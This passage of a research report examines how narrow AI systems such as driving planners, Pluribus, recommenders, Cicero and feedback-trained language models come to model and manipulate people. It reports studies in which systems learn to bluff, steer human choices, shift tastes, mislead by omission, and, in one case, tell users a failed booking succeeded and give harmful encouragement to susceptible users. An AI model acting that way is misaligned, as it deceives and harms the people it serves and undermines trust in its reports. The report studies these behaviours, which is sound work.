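It is less clear how much the copies themselves contribute. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training one car at a time in the same simulator. Companies are nonetheless using the method. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the autonomous-truck developer Plus describes training its trucks this way for rare interactions.

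### How a poker program learned to bluff

An agent trained without human data is a worse partner for people, but not necessarily worse at misleading them. Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Facebook AI says that Pluribus taught itself by self-play, "with no examples or guidance on strategy". It bluffs by betting on weak hands as if they were strong.

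According to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* calls a very high rate. (The big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets that start a hand.)

A much smaller game shows why bluffing needs no knowledge of people. There are 2 chips in the pot. Ann is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one, and only she knows which. Ben has a hand that beats the weak one and loses to the strong one. Ann can bet 2 chips or check, which means showing the hands without betting. If she bets, Ben can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching her bet. Ann always bets when her hand is strong, so her only decision is how often to bet when it is weak.

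| How often Ann bets a weak hand | Her average gain if Ben always folds | Her average gain if Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 2 |
| Half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always | 2 | 1 |

If Ann never bluffs, Ben should fold whenever she bets, and she makes 1 chip per hand. If she always bluffs, Ben should call, and she still makes 1. If she bluffs half the time, she makes 1.5 whether he calls or folds. Bluffing half the time is her strategy in the game's Nash equilibrium, the concept Schwarting and colleagues applied to merging.

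Self-play pushes agents towards this mixture. If copies of an agent never bluff, their opponents learn to fold, which makes bluffing profitable until the copies bluff so often that opponents learn to call. Brown gave the same basic explanation in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, saying that if the program bet only on good hands, its opponents would know to fold. With six players, equilibrium play no longer guarantees a result, but hidden cards still make a predictable player easy to beat.

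Ann's 1.5 chips do not depend on whether Ben is timid, tired or new to the game, so she does not need to know these things about him. Pluribus likewise plays a fixed strategy and does not adapt to its opponents' habits. Its own unusual habits do not hurt its results either. Carnegie Mellon University notes that it used "donk betting", calling in one round and opening the next with a bet, which most human players avoid. In Overcooked, an equally unusual habit would confuse a partner and lower the score.

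A bluff resembles manipulation in that training favours it, it hides something from the opponent, and the opponent may lose money. But poker players have agreed to a game in which everyone may bluff. Like the footballer's varied penalty kicks, a bluff also works on an opponent who knows how often to expect it. When Ann bets, a well-informed Ben correctly thinks there is a one-in-three chance that her hand is weak.

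Pluribus still shows that a system can mislead people without knowing much about them. It needed only hidden information, opponents who respond to what they see, and a reward for winning. Driving meets some of these conditions, since GIGAFLOW's agents cannot see one another's goals and can gain when others give way. A car trained like this might learn to inch forwards as if it would not stop. The rules of poker fix what a bet costs and what it can win, but on a road this bluff would make people give way only if they read the movement roughly as the car's copies had in training.

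## Driving systems built on language models

GIGAFLOW's drivers began training with no information about people. Other developers start with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing and pictures, then teach it to drive. The finished system has a narrow job, but the original model could already write about impatience, good manners or how to win an argument. These systems are therefore the hardest case for the view that a narrow agent will know little about people.

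### Turning a language model into a driver

Waymo built its research model EMMA, an early example of these systems, by training Google's general-purpose model Gemini further on driving (Hwang et al., 2024). EMMA received camera images and text that gave the route instruction and the car's recent positions. It then wrote, as text, the coordinates the car should pass through over the next few seconds. Having the model first write out a description of the scene and a decision improved its planned paths by 6.7%. EMMA could handle only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

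The chip maker NVIDIA has taken the idea further with its Alpamayo models, which separate the writing from the steering. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the company built the first model.

It started with Cosmos-Reason, a language model that also takes in images. NVIDIA had trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about pictures and video to teach it what the company calls physical common sense. Further training material came from fields as far from driving as healthcare and retail.

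The model then trained on 80,000 hours of driving data from 25 countries. It learned to predict the path the human driver took over the next six seconds, given the last two seconds of video from two forward-facing cameras.

NVIDIA then added written reasoning to 700,000 clips. An annotator first watches only the two seconds before a decision and lists what might have caused it. The annotator then watches what the driver did, picks the decision from a fixed list (such as yielding or adjusting speed to find a gap) and writes a short explanation. The explanation may mention only causes that were visible before the decision, so that the model does not learn to explain decisions with hindsight. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of these labels, and general models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the rest.

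Finally, a smaller network called the action expert produces the path. It starts with random values for acceleration and curvature and corrects them in about ten steps:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, \text{Reason})$$

Here $a_t$ is the current draft of the car's movements, $o$ is what the car has observed, $v$ is the correction the network has learned to make, and $\delta$ is the step size. The correction depends on the written reasoning, so different words can lead to a different path. In the on-ramp merge, "the van is slowing to leave a gap" should produce a different movement from "the van is closing the gap". *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reproduces the instruction given to the model, a plain English sentence telling it to output the reasoning before the trajectory.

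A last round of training rewards the model for giving good explanations, driving the way they describe, and choosing safe, smooth paths. Another reasoning model grades the explanations from 0 to 5. When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but their consistency with the car's movements fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the reward for consistency raised consistency to 0.85.

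### What the written reasoning gained

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that had trained on the same clips but produced only a path.

| Test | Path only | Reasoning and path |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path, routine scenes | 0.83 m | 0.79 m |
| Distance from the human driver's path, hard scenes | 0.99 m | 0.87 m |
| Simulated runs in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
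| Simulated runs with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |

The distances are for the closest of six predicted paths. Reasoning helped the car stay on the road, and it helped most in hard scenes. The evidence that it helped the car deal with people is much weaker. The difference in close encounters is well within the margin of error, and the other road users in the simulator replayed recorded movements and did not react to the car.

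The labels may be part of the reason. NVIDIA's guidelines suggest that annotators record each road user's type, position and motion, and how uncertain the forecast is. Annotators can add other causes, but nothing prompts them to record that a driver looked distracted or expected the car to stop. Most of this reasoning is therefore at levels 0 and 1 of the scale. If Alpamayo has learned much about people at higher levels, it probably did so before it was trained on the driving data.

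### What runs on the car

NVIDIA put Alpamayo-R1 in a test vehicle, which drove through city traffic without human intervention. The model took 99 milliseconds per decision on one of the company's powerful graphics cards. It spent 70 of those milliseconds writing about 40 tokens (one or two sentences).

Later models were larger. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on about 115,000 hours of video. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page from the same month, describes the Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Developers use them to train smaller student models, a method called distillation that Waymo also uses. NVIDIA's release announcement also describes large-scale reasoning in the cloud and specialised models in the vehicle.

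That division has since become less strict. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) covers reasoning models small enough to run on a car's own computer, including the new Alpamayo 2 Edge. Waymo's cars already combine faster driving models with input from a slower one trained with Gemini.

In December, NVIDIA (2026) also described using the Alpamayo family of models to guide robots other than cars, whose movements depend on the task as well as the scene. "Narrow" describes such a system's assigned job better than it describes what the model contains.

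### Inherited and acquired knowledge

A driving system can learn about people from data about its task, as MotionLM did from recorded traffic, or inherit that knowledge from a model trained for other purposes. Alpamayo does both, and the two sources overlap because GPT-5 wrote many of the driving explanations in its training data. Those explanations are task data, but they also contain a general model's account of why drivers act as they do.

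Scores on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, give a rough idea of how much driving systems inherit from general models. In NVIDIA's tests, Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with 7 billion parameters, gave acceptable answers to 62.2% of the questions. Cosmos-Reason, which is the same size but has additional training, scored 66.2%. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that answering "yes" to every question scores 37.6%. Most of the ability above that baseline was therefore already present in a model that nobody had specialised for driving.

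General knowledge seems to matter even more in unusual scenes. On NVIDIA's own benchmark for reasoning about such scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and GPT-5.5, which is not a driving model, scored 0.502. This general knowledge is the main reason to start from a language model. For example, police traffic breaks are rare in driving data, but people have written about them, about police authority and about what a raised hand means.

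A driving system built on a language model also inherits knowledge that driving would never have given it. Language models learn from text in which people often reassure others, make them feel guilty or change their minds. A system could not learn how to do these things from recordings of traffic, which show people braking, waving and walking into the road.

### Theory of mind and persuasion in general models

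Psychologists often test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. For example, someone moves Anna's keys while she is out, and the person taking the test has to say where Anna will look for them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2024) gave 40 such tasks to 11 models. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

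This ability proved fragile in other tests. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details such as making a container transparent, so that the character could see what was inside. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, still answered as if the label had fooled the character. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, found that models could usually state what a character knew but were much worse at predicting what the character would do. A driving planner has to make such predictions, for example about whether the van will brake. All these models are now old, so their scores are better treated as a minimum for what current models can do.

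The evidence on persuasion is stronger because it comes from experiments on people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had about 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The models persuaded largely by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

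Like the Berkeley planner, these models influenced people with little information about each person. Lacking such information may limit influence less than the tool AI argument tends to assume.

### What survives driving training

A model later trained on driving may have lost some of what it learned earlier. In a study that partly addresses this question, Kim and colleagues shrank Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model, by deleting the parts of the network that seemed to matter least. They then tested how well each version drove in simulation and answered LingoQA's questions.

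| Version of Alpamayo 1.5 | Parameters removed | Driving score, 150 scenes | Driving score, 100 hard scenes | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.75 | 0.51 | 73% |
| Keeps the parts that matter for the path | 24% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 37% |
| Týr-the-Pruner, an existing method | 24% | 0.79 | 0.59 | 34% |
| Keeps the parts that matter for either path or reasoning | 24% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 69% |

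The two versions in the middle of the table drove about as well as the original, but their answers were no better than saying "yes" every time. In one scene with a green traffic light, both answered that there was no light. Good driving scores therefore do not show that a model still has a general understanding of the scene. When the researchers removed 30% of the parameters, however, most of the competing versions drove noticeably worse too.

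The answers are an imperfect measure, because a model with deleted parameters might still use information that it can no longer put into words. Deleting parameters also differs from distillation, in which the student receives none of the teacher's parameters and learns only from its outputs. Knowledge that never affects those outputs on driving clips is therefore unlikely to reach the student. An untrained student that copied only paths would probably learn when drivers give way, but not how to flatter them. A student that was itself a small language model would also have knowledge from its own pretraining.

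These tests covered paths, collisions, questions about the scene and the quality of driving explanations. They did not measure theory of mind or persuasion, so they don't show how well Alpamayo or its students could still follow a false-belief story or persuade a reluctant listener. Researchers could measure this fairly simply by giving the same theory-of-mind and persuasion tests to the general model, the driving model built from it and the distilled student. A low score for the student would be only modest reassurance, because a little further training might restore an ability that driving training had suppressed.

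### Reading the passenger

So far, the car has affected people only by moving. A voice assistant lets it affect them through speech as well, and language models make such assistants much more capable. Volkswagen began adding ChatGPT to its cars' assistant in 2024, and Tesla added the chatbot Grok in 2025. An assistant can be entirely separate from the planner, so that what it has learned about people doesn't affect the steering. But Alpamayo 1.5 takes navigation guidance in words and answers users' questions, so a single model can both choose a path and talk about it.

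In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) deliberately connected the two channels. Their system, Intent2Drive, estimates a passenger's goal, urgency, physical or emotional condition, preference and tolerance for risk, then sets the planner to drive aggressively, normally or conservatively. It inferred high urgency for a mother taking a one-month-old baby to hospital, but selected conservative driving. It selected aggressive driving for a mother whose child was waiting alone at school after dark.

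The researchers collected scenarios from 226 adults through questionnaires and interviews. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on these scenarios and on variations written by GPT-4o, then tested it on 240 real scenarios it had not seen. They also tested larger models without this fine-tuning, including Kimi K2.5.

| What the model had to infer | Qwen3-4B, before training | Qwen3-4B, after training | Kimi K2.5, no passenger training |
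|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 6% | 70% | 76% |
| Condition | 18% | 77% | 64% |
| Preference | 53% | 85% | 76% |
| Urgency | 60% | 85% | 4% |
| Risk tolerance | 9% | 90% | 2% |
| Driving style | 61% | 85% | 58% |

In training, the small specialised model probably learned a good deal about the expected labels, along with something about passengers. Urgency and risk tolerance have only three possible answers (low, medium or high), so random guesses would be right about a third of the time. Kimi, the general model, scored 2% and 4%, which suggests that it was giving answers in the wrong form. Luo and colleagues also attribute these scores to trouble fitting evidence into fixed categories. On passengers' goals, where the answer could be in any words, Kimi did better than the specialised model.

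The scores also overstate the system's ability. Accuracy on the trip and driving objectives rose from 59% to 83% when the input included a description of the scenario, and some descriptions nearly state the answer. One describes a tired housekeeper as "seeking a smooth and restful trip home", which a real car would have to infer from her voice, face and posture. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested the system with passengers in a vehicle.

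Intent2Drive reaches level 2 for the person inside the car, and in more detail than any earlier planner did for people outside it. This helps a passenger who feels sick and wants a gentler ride, but it also means the car can push other drivers harder because its passenger is in a hurry. The planner's safety limits still apply, but the system has no courtesy term like the one Sun and colleagues proposed, so it does not weigh the passenger's urgency against the van driver's inconvenience.

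### When the car changes what it is measuring

A car that talks to someone to find out their state also changes that state. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) examines this problem in cars that drive themselves but sometimes need a person to take over. The paper reviews research on what Feng calls agentic driving, in which a vehicle pursues goals, remembers earlier trips and adapts its conversation to the driver.

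In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance could mean that the driver has understood the road layout or has only done as the car asked. A system trained on spontaneous glances might treat this one as evidence of attention, even though the car's request prompted it. The Berkeley car's probes had a similar problem, since a nudge could also make a distracted driver look up.

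Conversation makes the effect of the car's prompts harder to isolate, because the car can choose its next question based on the driver's last answer. Feng cites a test-track study in which talking to a language model changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the study did not establish whether they took over driving any better. Feng recommends experiments that randomly vary what the car says and when, and that record when it stays silent. Otherwise, prompts might appear to work only because the car tends to issue them in easy situations.

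A driver who has had good restaurant recommendations from the assistant might also trust it about a difficult merge, although the two abilities have little to do with each other. Feng presents this as a possibility that researchers still need to test. Some evidence suggests that people's satisfaction is a poor guide. In one study, passengers negotiating with an automated car rated it favourably even as some of them tried to get around its refusal to speed.

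Speech also brings the car closer to manipulation than most of its movements do, because a passenger usually cannot check the car's explanation of why it braked, while a van driver can watch the car edge over and judge the gap. Feng warns that a good conversation after a driving failure could restore someone's confidence before the driving has improved. One such conversation might be an honest mistake, but if training rewarded the assistant for restoring confidence whether or not the car deserved it, the influence would be systematic and hard for the passenger to detect. It could be dangerous if the passenger then stopped watching the road.

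## Narrow systems trained to steer people's choices

When a car edges over to make another driver brake, it does so only to get through traffic. In other narrow systems, people's choices are the target, because engineers reward the system for what people pick, watch or approve of. These systems show more directly how much a machine has to know about people before it can manipulate them.

### Steering players in three games

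Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built systems to steer people's choices in simple laboratory games. They first trained a small neural network with a memory of earlier moves to predict what a player would do next, using records of people playing each game in its ordinary form. The records for the first game came from an earlier study. The researchers then trained a second network, the adversary, against this model of a player until it could produce the choices they wanted. They used the model because people could not have played enough games to train the adversary directly. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

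The first game uses rules from Dan and Loewenstein's 2019 paper, *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A player chooses between two squares 100 times and earns a cent whenever the chosen square pays out. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will pay, and it tries to make the player favour a target square that the researchers picked. It has to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it can't make the target pay more often.

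The adversary got around this limit by hiding rewards. If the human model gives a 90% chance that the player will pick the target next, a reward placed on the other square has a 10% chance of being found. If the adversary could place every reward at moments like this, the player would find about 22 of the target's rewards and two or three of the other square's, and would reasonably conclude that the target was better.

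In simulations, the adversary first put rewards on the target several times in a row, then put rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square once without a reward, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

In the second game, players pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the player. It put more rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert to them.

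The third game involves trust. In each of ten rounds, the player receives 20 units of money and can invest any part of it with a trustee, played by the adversary. The investment triples, and the trustee decides how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal. The profit-maximizing trustee made generous repayments at first, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round.

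| Game | People who trained the human model | People the adversary faced | Units in the model's memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 10 | Players chose the target 70% of the time |
| Holding back | 770 | 139 | 8 | 11.7 errors per player, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust, selfish trustee | 232 | 209 | 3 | Trustee earned significantly more than one that repaid at random |
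| Trust, fair trustee | 232 | 155 | 3 | Significantly smaller gap between the two sides' earnings |

The selfish trustee and the adversary in the first game meet the definition of manipulation given earlier. Training favoured their influence on the players, who could not see its purpose and could lose a little money because of it.

### How little psychology the model held

The memory sizes in the table, which come from the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, are tiny. Three numbers, updated each round, were enough to help a machine win people's trust and then exploit it. Nobody gave the model a concept of trust or greed, and it had no information about a player's life outside the game. It learned only how people's next moves tend to depend on their earlier moves and on what those moves earned.

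The adversary had still learned to exploit habits specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time. That adversary managed only 58% against the model of human players, and the one trained on the human model managed only 55% against Q-learning.

A rule based on a single idea from psychology can steer players about as well in the first game. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, wrote such a rule by hand, assuming that people like regularity. The target square gave a reward on every second click, then every third, and so on, but the pattern stopped if the player tried the other square. The 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the time. Players who divided their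 choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6, so being steered left players with fewer rewards.

This rule beat every other entry in an international competition to bias players' choices. The organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, nonetheless concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that quantitative models were the most successful approach. Technion UK (2025) also reports that the best schedule came from a computational model called CATIE. The claims for the rule and for the models probably concern different parts of the competition, since some entries fixed the rewards in advance and others, like the regularity rule, responded to each player.

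In a more complicated task, a model learned from data did have an advantage. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI assistant that worked with 25 human teams for ten rounds and then tried to worsen their decisions for another fifteen. The assistant lowered the teams' scores by a statistically significant amount when it used a model learned from data (p < 0.01). The effect was weaker and not statistically significant when it used a model based on a theory of how people think (p = 0.12).

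Some people are much harder to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used a network of only four units to model adversarial steering in two similar games, and classed 36% of people as resistant. People's habits before the steering began partly predicted how susceptible they would be (a correlation of −0.60). George and colleagues propose protecting users by fitting the same kind of model to records of their behaviour and looking for signs that a company is steering them.

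These games made steering people unusually easy. The adversary controlled nearly everything the player could learn, the player had few options, and a wrong choice cost 20 cents at most. The results are good evidence that a machine can exploit people in a restricted setting after learning from a few hundred strangers, but much weaker evidence that a ten-unit network could change a decision people cared about.

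### Why a recommender might change people's tastes

Recommender systems choose what to show people in a feed or a shop, and companies often reward them for engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a recommender rewarded for long-run engagement has an incentive to change what people like, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Perhaps more content suits those preferences, or people who hold them respond more strongly.

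Suppose someone opens a video app twice. They will watch a cooking video for 6 minutes on either visit. They will watch their first gossip video for only 4 minutes, but it will give them a taste for gossip, so they will watch a second one for 10.

| Videos shown | Minutes watched | Minutes by the viewer's original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, then cooking | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 |
| Gossip, then gossip | 4 + 10 = 14 | 8 |

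A recommender that counts only the current visit shows cooking both times. One that counts both visits equally shows gossip. If it discounts the second visit by a factor $\gamma$, it shows gossip whenever $4 + 10\gamma > 6 + 6\gamma$, or $\gamma > 0.5$. It only has to learn from other viewers that gossip on the first visit tends to lead to a long second one, which doesn't require any representation of taste.

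The last column shows why engagement is a poor measure of whether the viewer benefits. Carroll and colleagues propose adding two further scores to the recommender's objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{rnd})\right]$$

The first term scores the chosen content by the user's current preferences, $u_t$, to measure engagement. The second scores it by the preferences the user started with, $u_0$. The third scores it by the preferences the user would have developed if the system had shown content at random, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a rough stand-in for natural change. In the video example, a recommender with only the first two terms chooses cooking when $\nu_1$ is above 0.5, because $12 + 12\nu_1$ is then more than $14 + 8\nu_1$.

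The experiment used simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever the feed made convenient. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, which made those users easier to engage.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with the added scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

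The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its content had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. It had moved most of them to one narrow range of tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed people in the same direction, though less strongly, so removing the long-run reward reduces the problem without eliminating it. The added scores prevented most of the shift. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unrestricted long-run system, which would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

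A real company cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer them from users' past choices. A restricted recommender trained with this human model still did far better on the combined scores than an unrestricted one (15.5 against 3.4). But the model's estimate of the unrestricted recommender's score was 7.2, about twice the true score. A company that relied on such a model could therefore underestimate how much its feed was changing people.

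The evidence from real platforms is less clear. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to displayed content affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. They also note that YouTube, Meta and others have worked on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, with significant gains in performance. Both conditions for the problem therefore exist outside simulations. But they wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice, and they designed their simulation so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to influence preferences.

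Even a field study that found a change in users' tastes would not settle the matter, because any feed changes tastes somewhat. Researchers would need to compare similar users of long-run and short-sighted recommenders and check whether the long-run system moved people towards tastes easier to satisfy.

### Cicero's model of its opponents

While a recommender influences people through what it shows them, Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, had to talk to them. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, negotiate privately in pairs and then move simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, an earlier agent trained by self-play had done poorly against several human players because it did not share their norms. Cicero therefore learned from 125,261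 games people had played online, about 40,000 of which included conversations, totaling nearly 13 million messages.

Cicero first predicts what each player will do. One network imitates human players, taking into account the board and the conversation so far. A planning step then adjusts its forecast for what would benefit the player:

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

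Here $\tau_i(a)$ is the imitator's probability that player $i$ makes move $a$, $Q_i(a)$ is the move's value to that player, and $\lambda$ sets how closely Cicero expects players to follow human habits. Suppose England has promised to retreat, and the imitator gives it an 80% chance of retreating and a 20% chance of attacking. If attacking is worth 1 point more to England than retreating and $\lambda$ is 1, the chance of an attack rises to 40%. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, it rises to 65%. Cicero repeats this calculation for the players until their predicted moves fit together. It has no separate step for judging whether a message is a lie, but it predicts a higher chance that a player will break a promise when doing so would benefit that player.

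Cicero then chooses its own move and an "intent" for each message, which is a set of planned moves for Cicero and the person it is addressing. Cicero's part of the intent is the move it currently plans to make. The other person's part is whichever of their plausible moves would help Cicero most. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the intent into a message, such as a request for support in taking Bulgaria.

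To teach the language model this link, Bakhtin and colleagues labelled the human messages with the moves they implied. They generated the labels with a network trained only on exchanges in which players appeared to be telling the truth. Other filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would reduce Cicero's expected results.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Players had only five minutes for each round of negotiation, which Bakhtin and colleagues think helped to hide Cicero's mistakes.

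Cicero is a narrow agent that covers more of the modelling scale than the driving planners do. It estimates what players want and how they would respond to each message it might send. It also tracks who knows what, so it does not predict that an enemy will react to a plan it has agreed privately with an ally. Tracking this is part of level 4, but Cicero reasons about a conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves and has no model of how a broken promise might affect a relationship several turns later.

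### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Their main argument is that its messages reflect the move it plans to make. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plans. Meta adds that these plans were often good for both sides.

Whether this amounts to honesty is disputed, and Cicero's design gives each side some support. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, then plays the latest version. It can therefore promise support that it plans to give at the time, revise the plan after talking to someone else, and attack without warning. The planning step also ties Cicero's own move less closely to what the conversation implies than it ties the moves it predicts for other players. A person who made and broke promises this way might not be a liar, but would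 be unreliable in a way that happened to serve their interests.

Cicero's filter for messages that would lower its expected results supports a stronger charge, that Cicero misleads people by omission. Telling a player about a planned attack would lower those results, so the filter tends to remove messages that reveal it. The target may then get friendly conversation in which every sentence is true but the most important fact is missing. Cicero does this reliably because it helps Cicero win, and it works only while the target doesn't know what is missing.

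People who play Diplomacy accept that others may mislead them, as poker players accept bluffing, so the harm is hard to compare with deception elsewhere. But the players in these games had not clearly accepted that one of the others might be a machine. The website told users that it had taken part in AI research, but Meta did not tell the players they were facing Cicero until the study was over.

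Cicero is still useful evidence that a system can be persuasive without being trained to lie. Its engineers linked its messages to the moves it planned, and it did well in a game where lying is common. Weakening that link would have required little new knowledge about people, since Cicero could already predict how they would react to a message.

### Learning which users to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies an incentive similar to the recommender's in a system that starts with much more knowledge of people. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests.

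The model changed within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error. When users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, it learned to encourage them. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.

The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. A short description of each user gave the model clues about which users would do so. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice.

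A simple calculation shows why. Let a thumbs-up be worth 1 point and a thumbs-down −1. Suppose the susceptible 2% reward only encouragement and everyone else rewards only good advice.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | −0.96 |
| Advise everyone well | 0.96 |
| Encourage only the susceptible users | 1.00 |

Targeting adds only 0.04 points per conversation, but the reward still favours it if the system can tell the users apart. The small average difference also makes the behaviour hard to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

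Dezfouli and colleagues needed records of hundreds of people's moves for each game. Llama had already learned from text how a dependent or gullible person might come across. Feedback led it to use that knowledge, even without descriptions that openly called users gullible.

Two attempted remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model helped more in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

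When Williams and colleagues asked the model to reason privately before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while describing how to manipulate them. The researchers caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it may not show intent.

Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They call the feedback in one of these situations unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that feedback can teach a model to target people, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in products. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

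Companies can limit the targeting by collecting feedback from paid annotators, because the model usually knows nothing about them and so cannot adapt to an individual annotator's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on people in general.

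## What the cases share and where they differ

The language model trained on user feedback encoded far more information about people than the ten-unit network that steered players between two squares, yet both learned to manipulate. ReD, Waymo's model of a careful driver, also encodes much more than that network, but its stated use is only to judge crashes. The amount of information a system has about people is therefore a poor predictor of what it does to them.

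### The cases side by side

The table uses the modelling levels 0 to 4 and the four elements of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It lists intent only where the studies describe a planning step that compares people's responses. The reward column covers rewards that directly measure something about the person.

| Case | Level | Source of the knowledge | Horizon | Does the reward measure the person? | Channel | Elements present |
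|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-road car | 0 | Engineers' knowledge of queues | Moment to moment | No | Motion | None |
| PDM-Closed | 0 | Hand-written rules | 4 seconds | No | Motion | None |
| Berkeley planner | 3 | Five hand-written features, one person's driving | Part of one encounter | Speed or position, in the user study | Motion | Incentive, intent |
| Probing car | 2 and 3 | The same, plus an assumed distracted type | Part of one encounter | What the car learns about them | Motion | Incentive, intent, some covertness |
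| Belief-entropy drone | 4 | Hand-written model of people's beliefs | Repeated encounters | Their uncertainty | Motion | Incentive, intent, some covertness |
| MotionLM | Up to 3 | Recorded traffic | 8 seconds | No | Motion, through a planner | Unknown for Waymo's current planner |
| GIGAFLOW | Part of 3 | Self-play, tuned rewards | One trip | No | Motion | Incentive |
| Alpamayo | Mostly 0 and 1 in its written reasoning | General text and images, recorded driving | 6 seconds | No | Motion, and speech in version 1.5 | None shown |
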